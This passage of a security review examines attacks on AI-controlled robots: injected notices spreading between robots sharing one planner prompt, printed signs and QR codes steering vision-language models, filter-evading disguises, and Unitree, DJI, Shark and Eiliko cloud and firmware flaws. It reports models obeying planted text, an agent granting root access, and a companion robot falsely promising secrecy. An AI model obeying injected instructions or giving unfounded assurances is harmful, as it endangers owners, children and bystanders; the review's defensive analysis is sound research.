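LLaMAR can control several robots at once. By default, it puts all their observations into one prompt and gets an action for each robot from a single call to the model. When the researchers placed a hostile notice in only the first robot's observations, the second robot did something hostile in all five runs. When they placed it in only the second robot's observations, the first robot never did anything hostile. With three robots, a notice seen by the first affected each of the others in three runs out of five, while a notice seen by the third affected neither of the others.

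Nagaraja and colleagues conclude that an injection spreads only to robots that come later in the prompt, because the model has already chosen the first robot's action by the time it reaches the second robot's notice. This is doubtful, since a language model processes the whole prompt before it starts to answer. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the model treats the notice as an extra job and tends to give it to a robot later in the list. When the first robot saw the notice, it mostly carried on putting food away while the second did most of the breaking.

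The researchers then gave each robot its own call, containing only its own observations. The second robot's hostile runs fell from three in five to none in five. That difference alone could easily be chance, but the earlier test of the shared call had produced five hostile runs in five. Combining the tests gives eight hostile runs in ten with a shared call and none in five with separate calls. This split would occur less than 1% of the time if separate calls made no difference.

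Separate calls stopped most of the spread, and the attacker's success rate for the pair fell from 90% to 50%. The robot that saw the notice still followed it, so separate calls don't help a household with only one robot. The robots also still shared a memory. The researchers tried twelve more elaborate notices, and one of them reached the second robot through that memory and got it to break something in one run of five, after it had finished its own chore. Ending a robot's session as soon as it finishes its task would prevent that failure.

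### A hundred runs of the same sentence

Dorzhiev (2026) says five runs are too few for a reliable success rate, and used a hundred in *RIPA*, a study from June. The setting was simpler: a simulated wheeled robot read a label and drove to one of two zones. An attack succeeded if injected text sent the robot to the wrong zone. Dorzhiev tested three injected messages on five models. One message openly told the robot to disregard its task, and the other two imitated the technical formatting of a legitimate instruction.

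| Model | Size (billions of parameters) | Open override | First imitation | Second imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n | about 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 8 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 284 | 99% | 93% | 61% |

Larger models weren't necessarily safer. The smallest model and one of the largest obeyed every time, while two mid-sized models resisted the open override but neither of the imitations. Dorzhiev suggests that these two had learned in training to distrust the wording of an override, though the study didn't test this. The study used only one model of each size, from several developers, so it doesn't show that size makes no difference.

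The hundred runs are less informative than they sound, because Dorzhiev turned off the models' deliberate randomness and repeatedly gave each model the same three sentences. So it isn't surprising that 12 of the 15 results are exactly 0% or 100%. DeepSeek's 61% partly reflects a slow server, since 15 of the 39 failures were replies that came too late to count. Repeating a sentence measures how consistently a model responds to it, but testing a hundred different sentences would give a better idea of what an attacker could achieve.

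Dorzhiev also tried attacks through sound and false sensor data, using DeepSeek. For sound, a speech program read the three messages aloud and another program transcribed them. Each attack worked in at least 29 of 30 runs, although the transcription almost completely mangled one message's formatting. There was no background noise, and every run reused the same transcription.

The false data imitated readings from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The robot's software turns lidar readings into a short description of which directions are blocked and puts it in the planner's standing instructions. Dorzhiev's invented readings made the robot turn or stop as intended in all 90 runs. This is injection only in a broad sense, because the data contained no order and the robot should stop for an apparent wall. The attack also requires access to the robot's internal network.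 Dorzhiev acknowledges that an attacker with that access could command the wheels directly, but argues that false readings would be harder to detect because the robot's logs would look normal. Authentication between the robot's components would block the attack, but it is off by default in ROS 2, the widely used robot software in the test.

A robot can also stop because of something it hears. Steinberg and Gal (2026) found in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* that a few words resembling a safety warning could make a robot halt, without a jailbreak. They tested seven defences that added instructions to the prompt, and found that these involved trade-offs. A good fix is difficult because a robot that ignores strangers' warnings may also ignore a guest who shouts that there is a child underfoot.

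### An input filter and its 10.2%

Dorzhiev built a filter that checks text before it reaches the planner. Fixed rules look for known signs of an injection, and a second language model judges the messages they flag. The filter stopped every attack that used a known pattern and raised no false alarms on 20 ordinary commands.

Dorzhiev then disguised the attacks in 19 ways and tried each disguise 30 times. The robot obeyed in 58 of 570 trials (10.2%), but all 58 successes came from two disguises, which worked 30 and 28 times out of 30. An attacker who found either one could rely on it. The filter also missed three other disguises, for a total of five out of 19, but the planner didn't follow those three.

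The second model never examined the two successful disguises because the rules had passed them as clean. Sending it every message might catch more attacks but would delay each message. The 20 ordinary commands raised no false alarms, but each named only one of the robot's destinations, and one effective rule blocked any message that named both. In a home, such a rule could block innocent commands like "take the mug from the kitchen to the bedroom". An action filter, which checks the planned movement, wouldn't have to recognise the disguise.

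### Printed signs in front of real cameras

Unlike the kitchen study and RIPA, *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used a physical robot. The researchers printed their attacks as signs and put them in front of a small robotic vehicle in a university building. A second vehicle stood in its way, so the right decision was to stop. The researchers photographed the scene through the first vehicle's camera, with and without a sign, and varied the lighting and positions.

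Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly chose to drive on in about 4% of cases. That rose to 88% with a sign on the obstacle and 92% with a sign beside it. For InternVL, an open model, the rate rose from 17% to 54% with a sign on the obstacle and 42% with one beside it. In one explanation, GPT-4o wrote that driving forward could cause a crash, then treated the sign as evidence that it was safe.

A sign that simply states what the attacker wants the robot to do often fails. Burbano and colleagues used an automated search to choose a sign's words and then its colours, size and position, and found that the words mattered more. They assumed that the attacker couldn't touch the robot or its software, but knew its task and standing instructions and could test signs on the same model beforehand. They designed each sign to work across many views of a scene, and the signs still succeeded at least half the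 time on average on new pictures. An attacker therefore wouldn't need to know exactly what the camera would see.

The second physical study is closer to housework. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, set up a robot arm's workspace with plastic fruit and vegetables and three coloured baskets. They placed one of 20 printed notes on the table and asked three models where the fruit should go. The models only judged photographs of the real table and notes and returned a plan, so the arm never moved. The researchers ran 5,670 trials, using three table layouts, three versions of the owner's command and a harmless note for comparison.

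The hostile notes worked in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note had no effect. Notes that looked like ordinary basket labels never worked, but notes that claimed authority worked on GPT-4o and Gemini in 57% to 80% of trials, depending on the command. When the owner spelled out the sorting rule, Gemini followed the notes 41% of the time, about twice as often as when the owner only named the right basket, apparently because some notes could then look like a change to the rule.

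In nearly every successful attack, the model's written reasoning mentioned the note. Samarakoon and colleagues argue that Qwen did better mainly because it paid less attention to text in the scene, and that it complied whenever it did mention a note. Their figures contradict the second claim. Qwen overlooked many notes, but when its reasoning mentioned one, it followed the note only 21% of the time, compared with 58% for Gemini and about 77% for GPT-4o.

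The team then tried three simple defences:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Telling the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Asking the model again whether the plan fits the command | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering all text in the picture | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Covering the text worked perfectly, but a robot that can't see text can't read a medicine label. A maker could cover text by default and uncover it only for chores that need it. However, the study didn't test notes written to defeat the defences, and RIPA's filter also worked perfectly until Dorzhiev disguised the attacks.

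The results of the basket test may not fully extend to dangerous orders, because the stakes were low. A model has no reason to refuse to put a plastic banana in the wrong basket, but it might refuse to swing the arm at someone. In that case, the note would also have to work as a jailbreak. The paper opens with a picture of a note on a coffee cup that would make an arm stretch out towards a person, but the researchers didn't test this.

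### Two robot dogs in public

At a 2026 cybersecurity conference in Taiwan, the security company VicOne showed a robot dog it had trained with a vision-language-action model (VLA). The dog made a heart shape with its front legs when it saw a picture of a smiling woman and took up a fighting pose when it saw a boxer. When a researcher put a conference flyer with large words about combat in front of the woman's picture, the dog threw punches instead, according to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*.

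This was probably prompt injection, as VicOne described it, but the demonstration doesn't prove it. VicOne had trained the dog to match pictures with gestures, so the flyer may have worked as an order, or it may only have made the scene look more like the boxer's. VicOne also sells security for robots, and it chose the robot, the training and the flyer. Still, the printed words did make the dog perform the wrong physical action, which the photographs of fruit baskets couldn't show.

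The second demonstration, at the Black Hat conference in August, used the Unitree Go2, the robot dog from the RoboPAIR experiments, with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0. Antipov (2026) reports in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* that a team called BT6 influenced the dog only through its camera and microphone. Phrases spoken nearby could make it behave more aggressively. In another test, a QR code contained an instruction to run up to a person and jump. Antipov reports only that the dog's behaviour changed noticeably after it read the code, although the headline says it attacked a person. The article gives no success rates.

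The QR code is clearly prompt injection, and perhaps also a jailbreak, since a model should refuse an order to jump at someone. The spoken phrases are harder to classify because many owners also give orders by voice. If a robot takes orders from any voice, a stranger can give it one directly, without hiding it in anything.

BT6 also reported conventional flaws in the Go2's software. Attackers can combine prompt injection with conventional exploits. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a CCC talk about Unitree's humanoids, researchers described how a single sentence, spoken or typed to the robot's AI agent, could lead to root access.

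### What can reach the robot from outside

Most of these attacks need a person or an object in the room, and someone who can tape a sign to the fridge could also do plenty of harm directly. This is a good reason not to treat the percentages above as a measure of remote danger. Many of the tests didn't involve a physical room. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks, lists PINA, an injection attack on navigation agents, as tested only in simulation, and TRAP, which uses printed patches against VLAs, as tested physically too.

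The objection is weaker when the material is delivered to the home, as a posted leaflet is. But nobody in these studies sent one to a household with a robot. VicOne's researcher held the flyer in place, and the company's chief executive only predicted that a home robot might one day follow a line in a newspaper advertisement. The attack would need a robot that reads text and acts on it, which a vacuum is unlikely to do. The leaflet would also have to be in front of the camera, with wording that worked on that particular model, and the sender might never learn whether the attack succeeded.

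The best evidence of a remote attack comes from a smart home without a robot. At Black Hat in 2025, researchers from the company SafeBreach and the Technion, an Israeli university, hid instructions in the titles of calendar invitations. When the recipient later used Google's Gemini assistant normally, those instructions could make it open the windows or switch on the boiler (Conference Intel, *Invoking Gemini for Workspace Agents with a Simple Google Calendar Invite*, 2025). Google introduced protections after the researchers reported the problem. A household robot whose assistant reads the calendar could have the same weakness, but none of these studies tested one.

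The other remote routes remain assumptions. Nagaraja and colleagues mention a compromised task queue as a way to tamper with the robot's orders, but they typed in the altered task themselves. A distant intruder could send Dorzhiev's false lidar readings only after getting into the robot's internal network. Researchers have shown that attacks using sound and printed text work at close range, but have only suggested that printed text could also work from afar.

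Authentication is more practical in homes than on streets, where a driverless car may have to obey a stranger holding a sign at roadworks. Burbano and colleagues reject it as a general defence for that reason, but accept that it can work where the trusted people are few and known, as in a household. A robot could take orders only from the people who live there and treat everything it reads as information. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, the CHAI group plans to study ways to authenticate written instructions and to check that they fit the robot's task. Checking that instructions fit the task matters at home too, because an owner who asks for rice wants the robot to follow the instructions on the packet.

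## Taking over the robot's own software

An attacker with root access to a robot's computer can make the robot attack someone without giving its language model an order. This is possible even if the robot obeys only the people it lives with and treats every sign and leaflet as information, not as instructions.

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes separate programs for chat and motion control on the Unitree G1, a humanoid that weighs about 40 kilograms, and a master program that starts and supervises both. An attacker with root access controls all three and can command the motors without changing the chat program. In *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025), Xiao Xuangan of DARKNAVY, a security company in Singapore and Shanghai, describes such a hijack. The attacker takes control remotely, then bypasses the official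 controller and drives the motors directly.

The attacker can also keep the language model running and falsify its inputs. Suppose the owner asks for hot water in a mug, and the attacker has altered the world model so that it records the mug as being where a child's hand is. Even a planner with excellent judgement would plan the pour. Olivier Laflamme gained root access to a G1 in 2026. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes his list of what an intruder could then do, which includes replacing the robot's AI models, tampering with its perception and switching off collision detection. A safeguard would help only if an intruder with root access couldn't override it, as with a hardware interlock.

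### Four investigations of one manufacturer

Most of the public evidence concerns Unitree, a Chinese maker of robot dogs and humanoids. Researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable, says Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. The amount of evidence about Unitree therefore doesn't show that its robots are less secure than others.

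Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published an attack called UniPwn in September 2025, the same month Alias Robotics released its assessments of the G1. DARKNAVY demonstrated its attacks late that year at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai, and in December at the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg. Laflamme published UniBLEed in August 2026.

| Finding | Class of flaw | Where the attacker must be | Robots | Repair |
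|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn | Shared key, weak authentication, unchecked input | Bluetooth range | G1, H1, R1, Go2, B2 | Unitree announced fixes; status disputed |
| Alias Robotics | Shared key, exposed cloud credentials | Already inside the robot | G1 | None reported |
| DARKNAVY, remote control | No encryption, weak authentication | Radio range | G1 | Next hardware generation only |
| DARKNAVY, AI agent | Prompt injection, excessive privileges | Able to speak or type to the robot | G1 | None reported |
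| DARKNAVY, cloud | Flaw in the management service | Anywhere | G1s on the internet | None reported |
| UniBLEed, chat program | Missing authentication, unchecked input | On the robot's local network | G1 EDU | No confirmed firmware |
| UniBLEed, Bluetooth | Missing ownership check, memory error | Bluetooth range | G1 EDU | Cloud fixed; no confirmed firmware |

### A shared key in the Wi-Fi setup

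A new robot needs the name and password of the home's Wi-Fi network, and Unitree's robots receive them over Bluetooth. Makris and Finisterre found three faults in this process. Every robot used the same encryption key, the check on who was sending the details was very weak, and the robot didn't check the details before using them with root privileges. Together, these faults let a stranger run any program on the robot. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* gives the range of the attack as about 30 metres.

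The third fault resembles prompt injection, because in both cases a machine treats input as an instruction when it should treat it only as information. Programmers have known for decades how to prevent this in a password field, but nobody has an equally dependable method for a language model.

The researchers contacted Unitree in May 2025. The company stopped replying in July, so they published in September. Nine days later, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. It's unclear how many robots received them. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) reported that the technology critic Benn Jordan used the Wi-Fi password field to run commands on a Unitree robot dog in May 2026. His robot may have had old firmware.

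INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in a Spanish government institute's vulnerability database, lists version 1.1.8 of the Go2's firmware as affected by UniPwn. In October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* described another case of unchecked input in the same robot dog, in the newer firmware versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4. It rated the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10 and reported no known attacks that used it.

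### Why a hackable robot got a B+

Mayoral-Vilches gave the G1's security a B+. In a shorter paper in *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), he and UniPwn's discoverers called it the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics. That assessment is hard to reconcile with the fact that any stranger with Bluetooth could take over the robot.

The grade makes more sense given that the full report deals mainly with two layers of encryption around the robot's configuration files. Mayoral-Vilches broke the outer layer, which used the same key on every G1, but couldn't fully break the inner one, which depends on the individual robot's hardware. Heise online's *39C3* reports that DARKNAVY's researchers concluded that companies like Unitree had put protecting their intellectual property ahead of protecting their users. Encrypting configuration files makes the software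 harder to copy, but it doesn't stop someone who comes in through the Wi-Fi setup. Both Alias papers also credit the G1 with having no secrets built into its software, which contradicts their own discovery of the shared key.

Alias Robotics also found that the G1 sent data about its battery, joints and software to servers in China every five minutes without telling the owner. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* says that the data included audio and video, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues couldn't confirm this. Video is unlikely, at least during their test, because the robot sent only 187,378 bytes to the main server in ten minutes, or about 2.5 kilobits per second, which is far too little for video. The full report also gives a rate of 1.03 megabits per second, about 400 times as high.

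The connections to those servers also carry software updates, so their security affects control of the robot as well as privacy. An AI security agent that Mayoral-Vilches ran on the robot found credentials for Unitree's cloud that any program on the robot could read. The server rejected an anonymous connection. The team prepared to log in with the credentials but decided against it for ethical reasons, so it didn't test whether an attacker could use one G1's credentials to interfere with Unitree's service or with other robots.

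### The language model as the way in

A language model's good behaviour can't protect a robot once attackers have root access, but in DARKNAVY's attack they got root access because the model misbehaved. According to heise online, the G1 uses a ChatGPT model to interpret spoken commands and turn them into actions. DARKNAVY spoke or typed a sentence that made this agent run commands on the robot's operating system with root privileges.

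The attack succeeded only because the model produced something it should have refused and the surrounding software carried it out with full privileges. A better model would have helped only with the first problem. If the agent had been able to call only a short list of permitted movements, or had run under an account with few privileges, the same sentence might only have made the robot wave or step backwards. The Go2 in the RoboPAIR experiments had a milder form of this weakness, since its planner could switch off obstacle avoidance. An agent doesn't need control of the operating system to handle a request to pick up a cup, so the maker has little reason to give it that control.

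DARKNAVY combined the attack with a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service, so an attacker no longer had to be near the robot to give it the sentence. The summary on CCC's website describes the result in one place as a takeover of any internet-connected G1, and in another as a takeover of any internet-connected Unitree robot. The narrower claim is safer to rely on. Either way, the attack met the conditions of access and command from any distance, which no attack on a robot's language model had done in the laboratory studies of jailbreaks and injected text.

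The researchers say this route gave them a root shell (a way to give the operating system any command), live camera pictures and control of the speaker. In a separate recorded demonstration, they had a G1 punch a test dummy when it heard a codeword. Qiao reports that DARKNAVY's Qu Shipei also took over a Unitree humanoid in front of a reporter from the Chinese news outlet Yicai. After about a minute, the light on its head turned from blue to red and it stopped responding to its controller. It then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. None of these accounts involves an attacker in another city making a stranger's robot hit someone, but once an attacker has root access, the main remaining task is controlling the movement.

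Unitree's software prevents the G1 Air, a cheaper version of the robot, from making certain complex movements. DARKNAVY's researchers spent two weeks working out how the restriction operated, then removed it. Limits that exist only in the robot's software are therefore not an independent safeguard against an attacker with root access.

Their attack on the G1's handheld remote control was simpler. The radio link had no encryption and barely checked who was sending, so the researchers could steer other people's robots without pairing. Unitree told them it could fix this only in the next generation of hardware, so current G1s will remain vulnerable for as long as they use that radio.

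### A key for every robot

Laflamme spent about three months on the G1 EDU, which Unitree sells as a separate model from the standard G1. *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes two independent attacks that each give root access to the computer that controls the robot's movement. The first exploits the chat program, which didn't properly check the files it received. According to *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (Laskov, 2026), the attacker must connect by cable or through the robot's own Wi-Fi access point.

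The second attack works over Bluetooth, like UniPwn, but by 2026 Unitree had made this harder. The G1 EDU had its own key instead of one shared by all robots, and only Unitree's cloud service could unlock it. The service checked that the person asking for the key had a Unitree account, which is free, but not that the account owned the robot. With the key, Laflamme could reach the Wi-Fi setup program, where a memory error gave him root access.

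Humanoid Guide cites a report that the authentication design behind UniPwn was still in Unitree's production firmware in 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Laflamme's findings, at least for the robot he tested, because he probably would not have needed the cloud service if a shared key had still given access to it.

Unitree's response was also much better than in 2025. Laflamme reported the missing ownership check in May, and the company added one between July 1 and August 6. It paid him $5,000, and he described the cooperation as close to ideal. Because the fix was made in the cloud, it protected every robot at once, without owners having to install a firmware update.

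The flaws inside the robot are harder to fix. The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware release repaired them. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (December 4, 2026) reports that the attack worked on firmware up to version 1.5.2. Since the cloud repair, an attacker needs either the robot's key or an account already linked to it. This shuts out most strangers, but not a former partner whose account is still linked, and possibly not someone who obtained the key before July.

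### How far one robot has infected another

A flaw is *wormable* if an infected machine can use it to infect another without human help, and that machine can then infect others. Makris and Finisterre described UniPwn as wormable because it needed only a Bluetooth signal and gave full control of the robot, so an infected robot could look for others nearby. Their published proof of concept only made a robot restart.

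DARKNAVY and Laflamme tested whether a hijacked robot could take over another. At GEEKCon, a hijacked humanoid used a short-range wireless link to take over a second robot within minutes, though the second robot wasn't connected to any network, according to Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*. Laflamme used two G1s in one room. These tests show only that one robot can infect one other, although Novel Bits, a newsletter about Bluetooth, wrote that UniBLEed could spread from robot to robot "indefinitely". Laflamme says that Unitree's new ownership check stops his method from working.

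For an outbreak to continue, each infected robot has to infect more than one other on average. A robot that can infect others within 30 metres covers an area of about 2,800 square metres. In a city district with 10,000 people per square kilometre, about 28 people live in that area, in perhaps 14 homes. If one home in 1,000 had a vulnerable robot, an infected robot would have an average of 0.014 others in range, and the outbreak would almost certainly end with the first robot. It would take about one vulnerable robot in every 14 homes to keep the outbreak going. This calculation ignores walls, which shorten the range, and robots that people carry from place to place.

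A laboratory or warehouse with 20 G1s is well past that threshold. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* adds that the spread would depend on how owners configure and update their robots. For homes, this kind of worm would be a worry if one model of humanoid became as common as a popular robot vacuum.

### The same mistakes in 2017 and 2026

In 2017, the security company IOActive examined more than a dozen robots from several makers and found nearly 50 vulnerabilities. Barker (2017), *AI & robotics severely lacking in cyber protection, new research finds*, reported that they affected business, industrial and home robots and included insecure communications, weak cryptography and faulty authentication. A year later, IOActive infected SoftBank's NAO and Pepper robots with experimental ransomware that disrupted their work and disabled the factory reset.

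IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) compares that survey with new tests of three consumer products: a robotic lawn mower, a window-cleaning robot and a powered exoskeleton. In those tests, IOActive and Alias Robotics found 38 vulnerabilities, 16 of them critical. That is almost 13 per product, compared with about four per robot in 2017. The testers chose different products in 2026 and an AI agent did most of the searching, so the increase doesn't show that robots have become less secure. The agent may have found flaws that people would have missed.

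The types of flaw are better evidence, and they have hardly changed. All three products had important interfaces that required no login. The exoskeleton accepted motor commands from up to 70 metres away, and an attacker could switch off the window cleaner's suction while it was working. In 2017, IOActive had recommended encryption, authentication, secure default settings and a way for researchers to report flaws. The three products reportedly had none of these.

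IOActive also argues that the need for expertise is no longer a barrier to attacking robots. The AI agent started with only the product's name and access to the product, although people guided the agent and stepped in when it reached the makers' cloud services. This is good evidence that the barrier is lower, but it hasn't disappeared for every robot, since Laflamme needed about three months to get through the G1's defences. IOActive and Alias Robotics both sell security services, so they have some interest in a gloomy conclusion, but their account of the basic flaws matches what independent researchers found in Unitree's robots.

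Some makers have become more responsive to vulnerability reports. Four of the six companies that IOActive contacted in 2017 replied, and two of those promised repairs they never made. In 2026, Hypershell, which makes the exoskeleton, told the researchers that it was not accepting vulnerability reports. Unitree went from ignoring reports to paying for them within about a year. It had set up a security department in the second half of 2025. According to Qiao, its competitors Deep Robotics and EngineAI still had none at that time.

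### Research machines and short radio ranges

Few families own a G1. In testimony to a US House committee, Robbins (2026) put worldwide shipments of humanoids from all makers in the low tens of thousands for 2025. This makes the DARKNAVY researchers' figure of more than 50,000 G1s sold, which Heise online repeats, hard to believe. Robbins also named research institutions and the police as early American users. The attacks on the G1 are therefore weak evidence of how many households are in danger today.

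*How secure are robots?*, from the Swiss university ZHAW, explains why the university's own Unitree humanoid was still secure after the disclosures of September 2025. A university has specialists who can isolate a robot. Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to put their robots on a separate Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth, but added that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real." Most families couldn't do that, so a robot that is acceptable in a laboratory may be much less safe at home.

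Unitree also sells similar machines to both kinds of customer. Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer, told Qiao that about 80% of Unitree's robot dogs in 2024 went to research, education and consumers. Unitree often shipped the dogs with developers' tools, such as remote login, still available. Carmakers normally turn such tools off before a sale. The mower and window cleaner that IOActive described were made for homes.

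The need for radio range is a more serious limit, because most people have no enemy who would come that close to attack their robot. In a block of flats, however, neighbours are within 30 metres, and people on the pavement may be too. An attacker may also need to be in range only for the first intrusion, and might then be able to control the robot from much further away. Help Net Security notes that an intruder could keep control of a G1 by changing its credentials or adding remote accounts, and Makris warned that malicious software could block later firmware updates.

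Two of the known problems at Unitree, DARKNAVY's cloud flaw and a hidden remote-access channel in the company's robot dogs, had no such limit. According to the OECD's *US Lawmakers Warn of Backdoor Threat in Chinese Unitree Robots* (2025), the hidden channel led a congressional committee to call for an investigation and sanctions. The lawmakers were concerned about prisons, police forces and the military, but flaws in cloud services have also exposed robot vacuums, which are in millions of homes.

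## Cloud flaws that expose whole fleets

When an order arrives, a cloud service that controls household robots has to check who sent it (*authentication*) and whether that person may command this particular robot (*authorization*). A hotel receptionist does the same by checking a guest's name and then issuing a card that opens one room. If the card opened every room, checking names more carefully wouldn't keep guests out of each other's rooms.

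In a typical service, the owner logs in with a password and the server gives the app a token, a long string of characters that stands in for the password. The app then sends the token and the robot's identifier with each order. The server should use the token to find the account, then check that the account owns that robot. If it skips this check, it will pass on orders from any valid account to any robot, and anyone can get a valid account by buying one robot.

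Developers can easily miss this flaw because it causes no problems in ordinary use. Each owner's app requests only that owner's robot, so every order reaches the right machine and the service passes its usual tests. Encrypting the connection doesn't help, since the server itself sends the data to the wrong person. OWASP, a nonprofit that studies software security, put this kind of flaw first in its 2023 list of risks in the interfaces that connect apps to servers. Unitree's cloud service had a version of it when it unlocked a G1's key for anyone with an account. That attacker still had to come within Bluetooth range, but intruders into robot vacuums and companion robots haven't needed to be nearby.

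### Ecovacs and the reused password

On May 24, 2024, Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard odd noises from his Ecovacs Deebot X2, a robot vacuum with a camera and a speaker. In the app, he saw that someone else was watching the camera feed and using the remote control. He changed his password and restarted the robot, but it soon began to move again, and a voice from it shouted racist abuse in front of his family. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported the case that October, along with two others. Also on May 24, an intruder used an X2 to chase a dog around a home in Los Angeles. Five days later, a voice from an Ecovacs robot in El Paso, Texas, shouted slurs at its owner until he unplugged it.

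Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try usernames and passwords leaked from other websites. It works on people who reuse passwords. This was a failure of authentication. The server may have checked ownership correctly, but the intruder was logged in as the owner.

The app also asked for a four-digit PIN before it showed live video. But in December 2023 the security researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke had shown that neither the server nor the robot checked the PIN, so an intruder who had logged in could get around it. Ecovacs said it had fixed this, Giese told ABC that the fix was inadequate, and the company promised a further update for the X2 in November 2024. It is unclear why changing the password didn't stop Swenson's intruder, but the server may not have cancelled the intruder's existing login.

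Credential stuffing reaches only customers who reused a leaked password. If an attacker has a million leaked passwords and one in 10,000 belongs to an Ecovacs owner who reused it, the attacker gains access to 100 robots. But when a service fails to check that a user owns the robot they are trying to control, owners with unique passwords are exposed too.

### One token for nearly 7,000 vacuums

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the token that proved he owned it. The servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could open live camera feeds, switch on microphones and put together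 floor plans of strangers' homes.

Lichtenberg's claim that Azdoufal had accidentally commandeered a surveillance network goes a little far, because Azdoufal reported the flaw to the technology site The Verge instead of exploiting it. He could presumably have moved the other vacuums too, since owners can start and steer theirs, but access to a robot's data doesn't prove that it would have accepted every order. DJI said that it fixed the flaw with two updates, on February 8 and 10, 2026, and that owners didn't have to do anything.

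Lichtenberg also takes the case as a sign that AI coding tools let people with less technical knowledge find flaws like this. The case is only modest evidence of that, because Azdoufal is a professional engineer. But he had no plan to investigate DJI's security, and he stumbled on access to thousands of homes while working on a hobby project.

The flaw in Shark's vacuums, which became public in July, was worse in one respect. Here the credential was a certificate, a digital identity document that a device presents to the server. *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (James, 2026) reports that a certificate stolen from one Shark vacuum let an attacker run commands with root privileges on others in the same Amazon Web Services region (a group of data centres). The flaw exposed live camera feeds, stored maps of homes and unencrypted Wi-Fi passwords. A researcher had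 reported it in March, and it was still unpatched on July 17.

Root access makes the repair harder. Intruders with the wrong token lost access once DJI's servers began to check ownership properly. But an intruder with root access to a Shark vacuum might install software that keeps working after the company repairs its servers, so Shark may also need to remove such software from the robots. The intruder could also use the vacuum to control a second robot in the house if that robot, like NAO, obeys any device on the same network.

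These flaws also help attackers target language models. Blindfold, the jailbreak made of harmless-looking steps, requires knowledge of the room, and a hijacked vacuum with a camera and a floor plan could provide much of it.

### Eiliko and the altered memory

Azdoufal's next discovery involved Eiliko, a small companion robot from Energize Lab that uses a language model to talk with children and adults. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), which retells an investigation by The Verge, reports that he could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be every active Eiliko, or about 190 per robot. The data also included more than 31,000 profiles of children.

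The service built these profiles by analysing the conversations. The profiles included names, ages, birthdays, jobs, relationships and personality traits, and were stored with email and IP addresses. One described a 52-year-old customer service worker as isolated and having trouble trusting her family. Azdoufal could also search the conversations by keyword, and a search for "suicide" returned conversations in which users asked about death. Photographs of children and short recordings, including one with a baby crying in the background, were stored at web addresses that anyone could open.

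The Verge then tested whether this worked on a new customer. A reporter, whom LiFO's *Το ρομπότ που άκουγε τα μυστικά των παιδιών είχε 13 εκατομμύρια συνομιλίες* (2026) names as Sean Hollister, bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes the next day. When he asked whether it ever told anyone else what he said, it answered, "Your secrets are safe with me." Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes. The model could not verify its answer because it had no information about the database's security.

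Azdoufal could write to the system as well as read from it. He remotely changed the memory of Hollister's robot and the way its language model responded. The robot began to call Hollister "Martha", told him that his parents had died in a car accident and said that the Earth was flat. When he objected that a teacher had taught him otherwise, it said that the teacher was wrong and that it had checked for itself.

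This attack used an ordinary flaw in a web service to control what a language model said, which makes it different from both a jailbreak and a prompt injection. A companion robot of this type typically sends its language model a set of standing instructions and some remembered facts along with the user's latest words. An attacker who can edit the instructions or the memory doesn't need clever wording, because the model is supposed to trust that material. Having the robot take orders only from family members and treat everything else as information wouldn't help either, because the child speaking to it really is the family's child and the conversation contains nothing suspicious.

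Some safeguards held, and the robot warned Hollister not to get into a stranger's car when he asked about it. When he asked whether vaccines cause autism, it said only that it was still learning about the subject, which avoids a falsehood but isn't reassuring. But in a later test, Azdoufal asked Hollister to reconnect the robot to the internet, and it then delivered sexually explicit, coercive commands.

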